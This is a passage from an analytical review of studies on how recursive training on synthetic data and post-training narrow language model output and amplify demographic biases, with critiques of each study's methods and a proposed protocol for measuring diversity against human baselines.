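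- **Repetition.** GPT-2 completed sentences from the web, and the researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. Over 13 rounds, the average rose from 0.4 to 0.6 with top-p sampling and from 2.5 to 5.7 with beam search. The second increase exceeded the predicted limit.

Feedback can also reduce an unwanted trait. About 23 percent of the original sentence endings were toxic, compared with 14.5 percent of the first model's completions. With beam search, feedback lowered toxicity further, to 11.5 percent, widening the gap between the model's output and the original data.

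### Later work on images and political news

In *Fairness Feedback Loops* (2024), Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot trained chains of image generators and classifiers on their predecessors' output. In a chain trained on photographs of celebrities, one gender eventually disappeared from the generated images. The group that came to dominate was hard to predict and did not always start with the advantage.

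They also found that comparing each classifier with the previous one hid the problem. A classifier could appear almost perfectly accurate and completely fair when measured against its predecessor's labels, even while the whole chain of classifiers moved away from the original data.

In *Bias Amplification*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 on 1,518 American political news articles, divided equally among left-leaning, center-leaning and right-leaning outlets. They then ran ten rounds in which each model trained only on the previous model's continuations of those articles. A classifier judged 53.7 percent of the first model's articles to be right-leaning, and the share peaked at 67.6 percent in the sixth round. The center-leaning share stayed at roughly a third, so the increase came mostly from a drop in the left-leaning share.

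GPT-2 already leaned to the right before fine-tuning, when 46.8 percent of its articles were right-leaning and only about 5 percent were left-leaning. Wang and colleagues also used deterministic decoding, which can magnify a slight preference. The original data was balanced, so it doesn't explain the lean.

The later results are harder to interpret because much of the text was incoherent by the tenth round, and a classifier trained on real journalism may be unreliable on such text. Each condition also used only one chain of models, so the study does not show how much the results would vary between runs.

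### Five rounds of biographies

Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tracked the association between gender and occupation in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a base model with half a billion parameters. They started with 27,752 short biographies written by people, divided equally among 28 professions but not balanced by gender. Most of the nurses were women, and most of the surgeons were men.

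After training on these biographies, the model generated a synthetic set of the same size at a temperature of 0.9, then trained on that set. This cycle ran for five rounds. The model generated the text in two ways. In seeded generation, it continued the first 30 tokens of each real biography, so it produced a little over half of the text. In few-shot generation, the prompt contained three real biographies from a profession, and the model generated a new one.

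To measure bias, they showed the model real biographies it had not trained on and asked it to choose between the correct profession and a similar one, such as nurse or physician. For each profession c, the gap is its accuracy on men's biographies minus its accuracy on women's. The equal-opportunity gap combines all 28:

equal-opportunity gap = √[(1/28) Σ (accuracy for men in c − accuracy for women in c)²]

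Squaring stops gaps in opposite directions from canceling out. It also gives large gaps much more weight than small ones.

The table compares two chains of synthetic training with a control in which the model kept training on the human biographies. MMLU is a broad multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25 percent.

| Round | Seeded: gap | Seeded: MMLU | Few-shot: gap | Few-shot: MMLU | Human text: gap | Human text: MMLU |
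|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 | 13.2 | 42.1 |
| 1 | 15.8 | 42.0 | 16.4 | 40.6 | 12.6 | 40.3 |
| 2 | 15.4 | 39.5 | 18.8 | 38.8 | 11.3 | 38.2 |
| 3 | 15.9 | 35.5 | 15.6 | 29.2 | 12.4 | 36.3 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 33.8 | 13.9 | 26.9 | 12.6 | 34.6 |
| 5 | 19.4 | 32.1 | 13.5 | 24.6 | – | – |

With seeded generation, the gap rose from 13.2 to 19.4. It did not rise in the control, which is good evidence that the synthetic text, rather than the repeated training, caused the increase.

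Attorneys and nurses account for about two-thirds of the increase in the squared accuracy gaps between men and women. By the fifth round, the model was 49 points more accurate for male attorneys than for female ones, up from 21 points, and 43 points more accurate for female nurses than for male ones, up from 9.

Proskurina and colleagues interpret such changes as existing associations growing stronger, not as random noise. That fits the results for attorneys and nurses, but other professions are less consistent. The gap for interior designers, one of their examples, grew from 30 points to 49 and then fell to 21. For models (the profession), it changed from 7 points in favor of men to 21 in favor of women, then to 24 in favor of men. The combined figure therefore probably contains a fair amount of noise.

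The experiment also doesn't separate the possible causes. A sampling temperature of 0.9 would strengthen common wording in men's and women's biographies even if the model had learned that wording's frequency perfectly. Repeating the study at a temperature of 1 would show how much of the increase comes from the lower temperature.

### Whether bias appears before other damage

Proskurina and colleagues conclude that bias grows before the usual signs of model collapse appear, and they call this fairness collapse. Part of their evidence is that perplexity improved from 16.1 to 10.6 in the seeded chain while the gap widened. But they measured perplexity on the text the model had just trained on, which could hardly have revealed a decline in its ability to predict ordinary human writing. Synthetic text tends to be easier to predict, and a model gets better at predicting text it has already seen.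 Perplexity fell from 16.1 to 12.0 even in the human-text control.

MMLU is a better test, and its results only partly support the claim. In the first seeded round, the gap rose by 2.7 points and the MMLU score barely changed. Over the next two rounds, the gap stayed level while the score dropped by more than six points. The gap grew most in round 4, when the loss of general ability was already obvious.

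Most of that loss also occurred in the control, which scored 34.6 percent after four extra rounds, compared with 33.8 percent for the seeded chain. Training repeatedly on a narrow set of biographies seems to have damaged the model's general knowledge, whether the biographies were synthetic or human-written.

In the few-shot chain, the gap between men and women peaked in round 2 and then returned almost to its starting point. The decline may reflect the model's worsening performance rather than greater fairness. Its exam score had fallen to the level of guessing, and its accuracy on professions had dropped from 80 to 72 percent. A model that guessed every profession at random would have almost no gap.

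A second version of the experiment provides better evidence for the claim. The researchers returned to an earlier checkpoint before each round, so the damage from repeated training could not build up in the same way. With seeded generation, the gap was 17.5 after one round, and MMLU was unchanged at 42.2 percent. Over the next four rounds, however, the gap was 17.4, 14.2, 18.3 and 17.9, which looks like a single jump rather than a compounding bias. With few-shot generation, the gap grew more steadily, from 16.4 to 18.9.

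Other measures of bias also give conflicting results. In the original seeded chain, a score based on gender stereotypes doubled from 0.51 to 1.02. On CrowS-Pairs, which tests whether a model gives a stereotyped sentence a higher probability than a similar one, the share of stereotyped choices rose from 57.8 to 61.3 percent in the first round but ended at 55.6 percent. The study is good evidence that one round of training on synthetic data can increase gender bias without an obvious loss of ability, but much weaker evidence that the bias keeps growing unnoticed.

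### Evidence from larger models

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, used GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 16 times as many parameters as the model in the biography study. They mixed human data with deliberately biased synthetic data, which made up 0 to 50 percent of the training set.

Adding biased biographies made the model more accurate at identifying men's professions and less accurate at identifying women's. The salaries it recommended rose for both men and women, but generally more for men. Over repeated rounds of fine-tuning, the disadvantage to minority groups grew, and eventually performance fell for majority groups too.

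Because the researchers wrote prompts to produce most of the bias, these results mainly show that a model can absorb and strengthen bias in its training data. They are weaker evidence of how much bias ordinary synthetic data would introduce. Synthetic biographies written without any gender cues or any attempt to balance men and women are more informative on that point, and they produced the largest disparities of all in hiring recommendations.

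When biased data made up 10 or 20 percent of the training set, performance generally improved on tasks only indirectly related to the bias, such as detecting hate speech, but it fell on directly related tasks, such as detecting misogyny. The average score across many tasks could therefore rise even as the model got worse at those that depend most on treating groups fairly.

### Remedies and their measured effects

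The most direct remedy is to remove the skew. Sampling at a temperature of 1 without truncation removes it from the sampling step but produces more incoherent text. Taori and Hashimoto's comparison of top-p sampling with beam search suggests that even a partial move toward plain sampling can help a lot.

They also found a way to make beam search more stable. Training GPT-2 for five times as many passes made it overfit, memorizing much of its training data. The final average number of quotation marks fell from 5.7 to 0.8, but perplexity on new text rose from 32 to 599, so the model had become far worse at predicting text it had not memorized. When Wang and colleagues tried overfitting on political news, the bias fell only in the early rounds, and the text deteriorated further.

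Keeping human data worked better in that study. After ten rounds, 41.9 percent of the output was right-leaning when a random 10 percent of the real articles stayed in each training set, and 42.7 percent was when all earlier data accumulated. Both figures are well below the peak of 67.6 percent without a remedy, but above the one-third share in the original articles.

Wang and colleagues nevertheless argue that preserving real data can prevent collapse without preventing bias amplification. Their evidence is a second experiment that began with only center-leaning articles. Even with 10 percent of the real articles in each round, the center-leaning share of the output rose from 72.9 to 88.2 percent. This is amplification compared with the first model, but it moved the output closer to the original data, which was entirely center-leaning. The experiment does show that real data can only pull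 a model back toward the proportions in that data.

They also report that bias and text quality are associated with different parts of the network. Of the 9,216 GPT-2 neurons they examined, 3,243 had weights that changed with political bias, 1,033 had weights that changed with text quality, and 389 were in both groups. If the two groups were unrelated, about 364 neurons would fall into both by chance, so the overlap gives no sign of a common cause. But correlations like these can't establish that the causes are separate.

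Developers can reweight original data that is itself skewed. In the 60/40 example, a developer who wanted equal shares could give texts about women 1.5 times the weight of texts about men. Wyllie and colleagues tested a similar method, which draws each training batch as evenly as possible from every combination of group and label. It reduced unfairness in the classifier chains for three of their four image datasets. It did not help with the fourth, a set of faces, because the generator produced too few images of most racial groups to choose from. Rebalancing helped much less when half of the training data was real, because the real data had already slowed the decline.

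When a group is small, reweighting gives its few texts large weights, so the result depends heavily on which texts happen to be in the sample. Wang and colleagues point out that this extra sampling error could itself contribute to model collapse.

Li and colleagues tried three remedies that leave the amount of synthetic data unchanged. One adds a note to the text warning of possible bias, another masks words that identify a group, and the third changes the training loss to bring synthetic text closer to real text. Each helped with some tasks and types of bias but not others. They tested only one round of fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether the benefits would last or a small remaining bias would build up again.

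## Choosing what to compare the output with

Similarity scores are hard to interpret without a baseline, because they have no natural scale. Two reviews of the same novel share a title, characters and the usual vocabulary of book reviews, so their embeddings will be fairly similar even if one reviewer loved the book and the other hated it. An average similarity of 0.8 could mean that a model keeps repeating itself, or it could be the average for responses that a group of people would write to the same prompt.

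### Five possible references

| Reference | Question it helps answer | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Did the model lose variety that its data contained? | Most companies don't publish their data, and a corpus rarely holds many answers to one prompt |
| Human answers to the same prompt | Is the model less varied than people? | They are expensive to collect, and some respondents may use chatbots |
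| Population statistics | Does the output match the world, for example in occupations or opinions? | They exist only for things that someone has counted |
| The base model | What did post-training change? | Its output already differs from its data and is often off topic |
| Different ideas in answer to one prompt | How similar are responses merely because they answer the same prompt? | Someone has to decide which ideas are different |

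The similarity between pairs of different ideas gives a lower bound for similarity scores, not a target for a model. A model whose responses scored that low would never repeat an idea, but any large group of people would repeat some.

### Book reviews and their probable source

*Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, by Fan Wu, Emily Black and Varun Chandrasekaran, compares model output with probable training data. The researchers chose 742 books from Goodreads, a website where readers review books, and took ten reviews of each. Several models then wrote up to ten usable reviews of each book. A classifier labeled every review positive (1) or negative (0), and the researchers averaged the labels for each book.

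Their most positive band covers averages above 0.95. An average of ten reviews can be that high only if all ten are positive. The last column below gives the share of positive reviews that would produce each result if readers liked every book equally.

| Source of the reviews | Books with only positive reviews | Equivalent share of positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Goodreads users | 2.8% | 70% |
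| Llama 2, base model | 5.9% | 75% |
| Vicuna, Llama 2 after supervised fine-tuning | 44.7% | 92% |
| Llama 2 chat, after reinforcement learning | 82.1% | 98% |

With the same prompt, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote only positive reviews of every book. Asking Llama 2 chat to write as various named people reduced its figure from 82.1 to 58.1 percent, still far above the Goodreads figure.

The base model stayed close to the human reviews, so most of the change came from post-training. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran conclude that reinforcement learning from human feedback reduces diversity the most, but their comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because different developers fine-tuned Vicuna and Llama 2 chat on different data.

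The classifier may account for part of the gap. It is 91.3 percent accurate on a standard test, and at that rate a book with ten positive reviews would have only a 40 percent chance of getting ten positive labels. Llama 2 chat's reviews got ten positive labels much more often than that, so they must be easier to classify than the test sentences. Human reviews that mix praise and complaint are probably harder to classify.

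The researchers also had to assume that Goodreads was in the training data. Even if it was, a model asked for a book review could also draw on publishers' blurbs and newspaper reviews, which may be more positive. The base model's similar results suggest that Goodreads is still a reasonable reference.

A second experiment used 100 easy programming-contest problems, with 20 correct human solutions and at least 20 correct model solutions to each. A plagiarism detector found no overlap among the human solutions but a great deal among those from GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. This experiment compares one model's repeated answers with the work of many programmers. That is the right comparison if thousands of people ask the same model for code, but it doesn't show that the model repeats itself more than one programmer would.

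### The dispute over the Artificial Hivemind

The best-known claim of narrowing based on similarity scores comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations and sampled 50 responses from each model to each prompt. For 79 percent of the combinations of model and prompt, the responses had an average cosine similarity above 0.8. Responses from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82 depending on the pair of models.

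As a baseline, Jiang and colleagues paired responses at random from the whole collection, which gave similarity scores between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2026 that this baseline is too low. A random pair might consist of a blurb for an invented religion and an explanation of what more oxygen would do to the air. Two responses to the same prompt will be more similar than that if they stay on topic, whether people or models write them.

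They proposed a stricter baseline, which pairs responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. They built it from responses by 43 of the original study's models. For 15 prompts, a language model labeled the idea in each response, and for 50 prompts, an algorithm grouped the responses by their embeddings.

| Pairs of responses | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
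|---|---|---|---|
| Different prompts | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (labels) | 0.70 | 54% | 20% |
| Same prompt, different ideas (embedding groups) | 0.72 | 61% | 32% |
| Same prompt, any ideas, as Jiang and colleagues report for min-p sampling | – | 81% | 61% |

A cosine similarity above 0.8 is poor evidence that two responses express the same idea. Given one pair of responses that shares an idea and one that doesn't, cosine similarity is higher for the matching pair only 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

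Same-prompt pairs in the original study still exceed 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. This ratio is uncertain because Jiang and colleagues' text describes the 61 percent as a share of pairs, while their chart seems to show averages for whole sets of responses. People repeat ideas too, so human answers would also exceed the different-idea baseline. The remaining gap therefore shows that models repeat ideas, but not that they do so more than people.

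The two teams also disagree about the metaphors for time. Jiang and colleagues reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and described the responses as two clusters, a large one about rivers and a smaller one about weavers. But two dimensions capture only 18 to 19 percent of the variation in the 43 models' responses. When Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label those responses, 90.2 percent mentioned a river and only 3.3 percent mentioned anything to do with weaving. The rest used many other images, each in only a few responses.

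The correction removes the second cluster but makes the first look even more dominant. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own sample from 15 mostly newer models, a river still appeared in 80.5 percent of responses. But time is an extreme case. Across twelve topics, the most common idea had a 68 percent share for time but only 23 percent for nature.

To show how hard it is to tell models apart, Jiang and colleagues took the 50 most similar of the 1,250 responses to each prompt. These came from about eight models on average. If the models were completely distinct, all 50 would come from one model, while 50 responses drawn at random would come from about 22. Eight falls between these figures, so it is hard to interpret without knowing the result for a varied group of writers.

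Neither study has a human baseline. Rivers are an ancient metaphor for time, and people might use them as often as language models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but discarded the few they got because they suspected that chatbots had written most of them.

Jiang and colleagues are more cautious when they discuss limitations than when they present their main results. They acknowledge that the contrast between rivers and weavers may oversimplify, that embeddings may miss some creative variation, and that some convergence among models is to be expected. They also leave open what causes the convergence.

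### Whether prompting is enough

Jiang and colleagues tested min-p sampling at a temperature of 2 and found that responses were still similar to one another. They argued that developers need to fix the problem in training, partly because users shouldn't have to find the right settings themselves.

Schaeffer and colleagues object that the failure of one sampling method is weak evidence about others, and that the original study tested no change to training. Min-p may be a particularly bad test, because when Schaeffer and two coauthors reanalyzed the human ratings collected by its inventors, they found no advantage over ordinary sampling in quality or diversity. Skobelev and colleagues' survey experiments provide some evidence that training can help, at least where people choose from fixed answers.

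Schaeffer and colleagues tested prompting by rewording the request for a metaphor in five ways and trying each version on 12 topics and 15 models. They got the largest effect by asking the model to write as a poet known for startling images, which raised the effective number of directions in the pooled embeddings from 43.7 to 120.2.

The gain in ideas was smaller. Under the most effective rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48 percent to about 35 percent of the responses that the labeling model could classify. But the share it couldn't classify rose from 20 percent to around 40 percent, and the effective number of ideas grew only from 3.3 to 4.0, an increase that could be due to chance. The researchers did not measure quality. Prompting clearly changes the embeddings and probably reduces the share of the most common idea, but there is little evidence that it produces many more ideas.

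Asking models for originality can also make them converge on a new common answer. In *The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026), 44 models gave only four different answers when asked to name a fruit. When asked for an unusual fruit, they gave twelve, but durian made up 44 percent of the answers and the top three made up 84 percent.

### One-word answers from 105 models

Parikh asks for one word and counts exact matches, which avoids the need for similarity scores. He gave 105 models 96 prompts, such as "Name a tree", and repeated each prompt eight times. For 28 of the prompts, one answer made up at least 80 percent of responses. Oak accounted for 95 percent of trees and hammer for 95 percent of tools. When asked simply to pick a word, the models chose "serendipity" 46 percent of the time.

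The one-word limit doesn't explain the agreement, because oak still led 95 percent of the replies about trees without it. The limit does affect names. The painter named most often changed from Picasso to Vincent van Gogh when models could write more than one word.

Parikh compared these results with what would happen if models chose among the same answers in proportion to how often each word appears in ordinary text. The top answer would then make up 12 percent of the total on average, instead of the 63 percent he found. This baseline is also rather weak, because people don't name vegetables or trees in proportion to word frequency.

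A better comparison comes from a study in which American students, around 2004, listed as many examples of various categories as they could. Parikh used each student's first answer. In the 20 categories that the two studies share, the top answer made up an average of 69 percent of the models' answers and 36 percent of the students', and the models' answers were more concentrated in 18 of the categories. Only 31 percent of students named oak as their first tree. Orange was the first fruit for 14 percent of students, but models gave it only 3 times in 828 answers.

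These figures count each model several times and each student once, so Parikh also counted each model only once, using its most frequent answer, in the 14 categories with complete human data. The top answer then made up 75 percent of the models' answers and 34 percent of the students', and the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for students. Repeated sampling therefore doesn't explain the gap.

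Wording can have a large effect on the answers. Diamond made up 30 percent of answers to "Name a gemstone" but 88 percent when the prompt asked for a precious stone, as the student survey did. For the six categories where the wording differed, Parikh repeated the question in the survey's words with 44 models.

The choice of people also matters. When asked for a country, 66 percent of the students named the United States, while models named it twice in 820 answers and were more varied overall. Students from one country are probably a lenient baseline for models with users around the world, since a broader group would likely give more varied answers in most categories.

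Parikh also used base models as a reference. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 base model gave the most common answer among the 105 models 23 percent of the time. Supervised fine-tuning raised this to 54 percent, and later training stages changed it little. Some of the increase comes from learning to answer questions at all, so Parikh compared the probabilities of about six common answers in each category. The base model already ranked the most common one first in 68 percent of categories. Fine-tuning did not change that share, but it made the most common answer more probable. In this model, fine-tuning seems to have strengthened preferences that pretraining had already produced.

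### How much of the human range a model reaches

One-word answers can't show which kinds of stories a model never writes. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So (2026) measured this with human responses to three tasks: thinking of uses for a rope, listing ten unrelated nouns, and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They randomly split the human responses to each task into a reference set and a held-out set of equal size, then collected the same number of responses from each model.

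A distance, ε, determines which responses count as close. For every reference response, Yang and colleagues find the embedding distance to its 15th-nearest neighbor in the reference set, and ε is the median of these distances. Their two scores are versions of recall and precision:

LLM Coverage = share of reference responses with at least one model response within ε

In-Boundary Rate = share of model responses with at least one reference response within ε

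Suppose people suggest four uses for a rope: lassoing cattle, lassoing cows and steer, making a swing and wearing it as a belt. A model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. Its lasso answer covers two of the human answers and its swing answer covers one, so its coverage is 3/4. Two of its three answers are close to a human one, so its In-Boundary Rate is 2/3.

The table gives averages for five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The held-out human responses went through the same calculation.

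| Task | Coverage, temperature 0.3 | Coverage, temperature 1 | Coverage, people | In-Boundary Rate, temperature 1 | In-Boundary Rate, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses for a rope | 20.8% | 49.5% | 88.9% | 91.7% | 90.0% |
| Unrelated nouns | 22.0% | 55.2% | 89.4% | 96.9% | 93.0% |
| Fan fiction | 39.9% | 53.4% | 88.5% | 95.9% | 89.9% |

These figures need to be compared with those for the held-out human responses. A second group of people misses about 11 percent of what the first group wrote, so 100 percent would be an unfair standard for a model. Yang and colleagues suggest that model responses outside the boundary are arguably less useful, but 7 to 10 percent of human responses fall outside it too. If a model's responses fall inside the boundary much more often than people's do, its output may just be unusually typical.

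The models fell furthest behind people on responses at the edges of the human range. When several models were combined, each additional model helped less than the one before, and the combined responses still covered less than a single human sample.

The size of the shortfall depends on ε. For fan fiction, the models' average coverage was 36 percent of the human figure when ε was the 25th percentile of the neighbor distances, 53 percent at the median and 70 percent at the 75th percentile. Coverage stayed below the human level in every task and at every setting, so the finding that models cover less than humans is more reliable than the estimates of how much less.

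Responses that match in the embeddings don't always match in content. Human and model judges reviewed 600 pairs of responses. For uses of a rope, they found 77 percent of the covered pairs clearly similar, compared with 23 percent of the uncovered ones. For fan fiction, the events were clearly similar in 32 percent of covered pairs and 11 percent of uncovered ones.

Another weakness of the fan fiction comparison is that the models wrote complete short stories in response to a brief prompt, while the human texts were excerpts from a fan fiction website. The passages that one Qwen model failed to reach had more sentence fragments and more characters from outside the Harry Potter books. This could mean that the model's output lacks variety, but people writing 200-word stories to the same prompt might also have used fewer fragments and outside characters.

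### A test protocol

A small team could test a model in five steps, for example to see whether it gives a narrower range of opinions about a novel than readers do.

1. **Reference.** Choose it before generating any text. For this question, ask readers exactly what the model will be asked and take steps to confirm that they write their own answers. Compare one answer per reader with one answer from each of many separate conversations with the model. A claim about models in general also needs a comparison that counts each model once.

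2. **Prompts.** Fix the prompts in advance, with several wordings of each, and report the results for all of them. *Generation space size* (2025) distinguishes output that is too uniform for a prompt with many good answers from output that is too varied for a prompt with few. A useful set therefore includes some factual questions as a control, such as who wrote the novel.

3. **Sample size.** Collect the same number of responses from the model and from people. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing an opinion at least once, the number of responses has to be about three divided by the opinion's share. Fifty responses are enough for opinions with a share of about 6 percent, but a 1 percent opinion needs 300. Check that the temperature setting works, because 47 of the 105 model services in Parikh's study ignored a request for a temperature of zero.

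4. **Null.** Split the human answers at random into two halves, compare one half with the other, and repeat this with many splits. Yang and colleagues used 50. Then compare the model with human samples of the same size. The result is evidence of narrowing if the model falls clearly below the range of the human comparisons. A test based on embedding similarity should also report the scores of pairs that express different opinions.

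5. **Quality.** *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* proposes measuring diversity only among outputs that meet a quality threshold. Apply the same threshold to the human answers, and report the results with and without it. Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran discarded reviews with a perplexity above 20, which removed about half of Llama 2 chat's reviews at a temperature of 1.5 without truncation. A filter like this can also remove good but unusual writing, so people who don't know which answers came from the model should read a sample of what it rejects.

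## Which groups, topics and claims go missing

An effective number shows how much variety output has lost, but not which people, ideas or facts have disappeared. To find out, researchers sort the output into categories and compare each category's share with its share in a reference.

### Generated workers and the US workforce

In *Generating the Modal Worker* (2026), van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral Medium to generate profiles of workers in 41 US occupations. They compared the genders and ethnicities in the profiles with 2023 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The paper reports more than 1.5 million profiles, although 10,000 per occupation from each of three models and 1,000 from DeepSeek add up to about 1.3 million.

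They first measured variety within each occupation, using entropy in bits. Bits use logarithms to base 2, so the effective number is 2 raised to the entropy. An even split between men and women has an entropy of 1 bit, or 2 effective genders. Real occupations average 0.66 bits, or about 1.6 effective genders. GPT-4, DeepSeek and Mistral average between 0.15 and 0.30 bits, or 1.1 to 1.2 effective genders, and Gemini averages 0.45 bits, or 1.4. In the typical occupation, every profile from DeepSeek or Mistral had the same gender.

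In 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the gender the model assigned most often was the minority in the real workforce. In 20 of those 27, the model made most of the workers women. Women make up 23 percent of real chefs, but all four models made most chefs women. Gemini made 78 percent of engineers women, compared with 15 percent in the workforce.

### Separating a shift from an exaggeration

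A model could make every occupation somewhat more female, or it could make female occupations more female and male ones more male. Van der Linden and colleagues separate the two with a logistic regression. For a given group, let w be its real share of an occupation and m its share of the generated profiles:

ln(m / (1 − m)) = α + β × (w − median w)

The intercept, α, is the predicted share in the occupation where the group's real share is at its median. The systematic shift is the difference between the predicted and real shares in that occupation. The slope, β, measures how quickly the generated share rises with the real one. If the generated share rises by more than one percentage point for each point of the real share, the model exaggerates the differences between occupations.

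For women, the median share is about 36 percent, α is −0.85 and β is 13.26. Those values imply the following shares:

| Women in the real occupation | Women in the generated profiles |
|---|---|
| 20% | 5% |
| 36% | 30% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 80% | 99% |

The models exaggerate the imbalance at both ends. The shift alone is a poor summary, because women are underrepresented by six points at the median but slightly overrepresented on average across all occupations. In separate regressions, GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek have positive shifts of 7 to 11 points, and only Gemini's is negative.

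The results for race are in percentage points. In the last column, zero means that the generated share rises point for point with the real one, and positive values mean exaggeration.

| Group | Average gap over all occupations | Gap at the median occupation | Slope relative to point for point |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | −31 | −32.1 | +1.13 |
| Hispanic | +17 | +9.4 | +0.43 |
| Asian | +12 | +3.4 | +2.10 |
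| Black | −9 | −10.8 | −0.89 |

The models' share of White workers is 31 points too low and their share of Hispanic workers is 17 points too high, so they are not simply copying the majority. A few extreme occupations account for much of the Hispanic and Asian excess. Gemini made 99.9 percent of housekeepers Hispanic, and the Asian share of Mistral's biologists was 87 points above the real figure. At the median occupation, GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek slightly underrepresent Asian workers, so the Asian excess is less consistent across models than it appears from the averages.

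The underrepresentation of Black workers is the most consistent result, with a shift of about −11 percentage points in all four models. Where about 11 percent of real workers are Black, the regression predicts that only 0.3 percent of profiles will be. The negative slope means that the Black share stays near zero in most occupations, whatever the real share is, so it does not show a reduction in stereotyping.

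A diversity score can't replace this comparison, because a model's output can be almost as diverse as the workforce and still have a very different racial mix. Gemini's average entropy for race is 1.26, close to the workforce's 1.3, yet it underrepresents White workers by 44 points and Black workers by 11.

The White shortfall needs a large correction, because US labor statistics record Hispanic ethnicity separately from race. Suppose an occupation is 60 percent White and not Hispanic, 20 percent White and Hispanic, and 20 percent Black. The official White share is 80 percent. A model that reproduced this workforce but gave each person only one label would describe 60 percent as White and 20 percent as Hispanic, an apparent White shortfall of 20 points. The models could assign more than one label but did so in fewer than 1 percent of profiles.

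The average gaps in the table add up to −11 points, but they would add up to about zero if everyone had one label in both sources. The models' Hispanic share exceeds the real share by 17 points, so it must be above 17 percent. The official figures would count most of those Hispanic profiles as White too, and doing the same here could remove half or more of the White shortfall. The same overlap probably explains much of what the paper describes as the near-complete erasure of mixed-race workers. It affects the Hispanic excess and the Black shortfall much less, so those are better evidence.

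All these results come from one prompt at default settings. Van der Linden and colleagues suggest asking for "a random" engineer instead of "a typical" one, which would show whether the models can produce more varied profiles on request.

### Patients in clinical cases

Medical teachers can use language models to write vignettes, short descriptions of fictional patients. In *Evaluating the Potential of Reasoning Large Language Models*, Docking, Li and colleagues (2026) generated 36,000 vignettes with o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, two models that reason before answering. For each of 18 conditions, they gave both models ten prompts requesting a US patient and ran each prompt 100 times. They then compared the results with published studies of who has each condition.

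| | o3-mini | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions with at least one race off by more than 20 points | 14 of 18 | 16 of 18 |
| Median gap, Black patients | +44 | +31 |
| Median gap, Hispanic patients | −14 | −9 |
| Median gap, White patients | −8 | −21 |
| Median gap, Asian patients | −5 | −4 |

Black people are heavily overrepresented among these patients but almost absent from most of the generated occupations. The same contrast appears within GPT-4, which overrepresented Black patients by a median of 15 points in an earlier study. The models seem to pick the group they most associate with each job or disease, since no single preference for or against a group can explain both results.

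Docking and colleagues found some support for this in a sample of 20 vignettes from DeepSeek-R1. Its reasoning often included the claim that a disease was "more prevalent in" some group, but no figures. That is a poor way to choose a patient. If a disease is three times as common among Black people as among other people, and Black people are 13 percent of the population, they make up only 31 percent of patients. If a model always chooses a Black patient for that reason, 100 percent of its patients with the disease will be Black.

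The researchers suggest that reasoning may make the problem worse by explicitly bringing up such associations. This is possible, but the evidence is weak because their GPT-4 figures come from an earlier study with different prompts. A lexical measure would have missed the problem, since the vignettes shared only about a third of their words on average and fewer than one pair in a thousand were near-duplicates.

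Models also differ in which groups they leave out. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested three Chinese models in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*. Ethnic minorities make up 10.3 percent of people with hypertension in China, but they were 20.2 percent of Qwen's hypertension cases, 1.5 percent of Ernie's and none of Baichuan's.

Baichuan's result may be due in large part to its default temperature of 0.3. If a model choosing once between two options gave a minority patient exactly the right probability, sampling at that temperature would produce one in only 0.07 percent of cases. The other two models ran at 0.85 and 0.7, so the study does not separate the effects of training from those of sampling. Liu and colleagues kept the defaults because earlier research had found that temperature made no significant difference.

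### Climate and poverty policies

There are no official statistics for topics, so Peter and colleagues used base models as the reference. They asked 29 models 64 versions of a question about the best response to climate change, 50 times each. A language model extracted the key terms from the answers. The researchers grouped 12,000 of these terms into 48 topics with the help of a clustering algorithm, and another algorithm assigned the rest, with an accuracy of 88 to 89 percent in manual checks.

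They then estimated the effect of post-training on each topic. If p is the probability that a response mentions the topic,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = baseline + effect of post-training + family effect + prompt effect

This is a mixed model, which combines effects that apply to every language model with effects specific to each model family and prompt. Some families may always mention nuclear power more than others, and some prompt wordings may make a mention more likely. The family and prompt terms account for those differences, so the post-training term captures the change common to the eight families. Large post-trained models have a separate term.

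Renewable energy and energy efficiency gained the most prominence, while socio-political approaches (such as collective action), alternative economic systems and nuclear energy became less prominent. For renewable energy, the estimated effect in large post-trained models was 3.8, which the paper describes as making the topic about 45 times more likely to appear. But an effect of 3.8 multiplies the odds by about 45 (e^3.8), not the probability. If a base model mentioned renewable energy in 20 percent of its answers, the effect would raise that to 92 percent, or 4.6 times as often. For rare topics, the change in odds and the change in probability are nearly the same. An effect of −2, as for nuclear energy, would cut a 10 percent share to about 1.5 percent.

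Four widely used commercial models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5 Nano, again included nuclear energy and carbon pricing in their answers but mentioned alternative economic systems even less. Having these models brainstorm 15 ideas first made their final answers somewhat more varied, but also reduced mentions of clean transportation. The answers from ClimateGPT, a model fine-tuned for climate questions, stayed closest to those of the base models.

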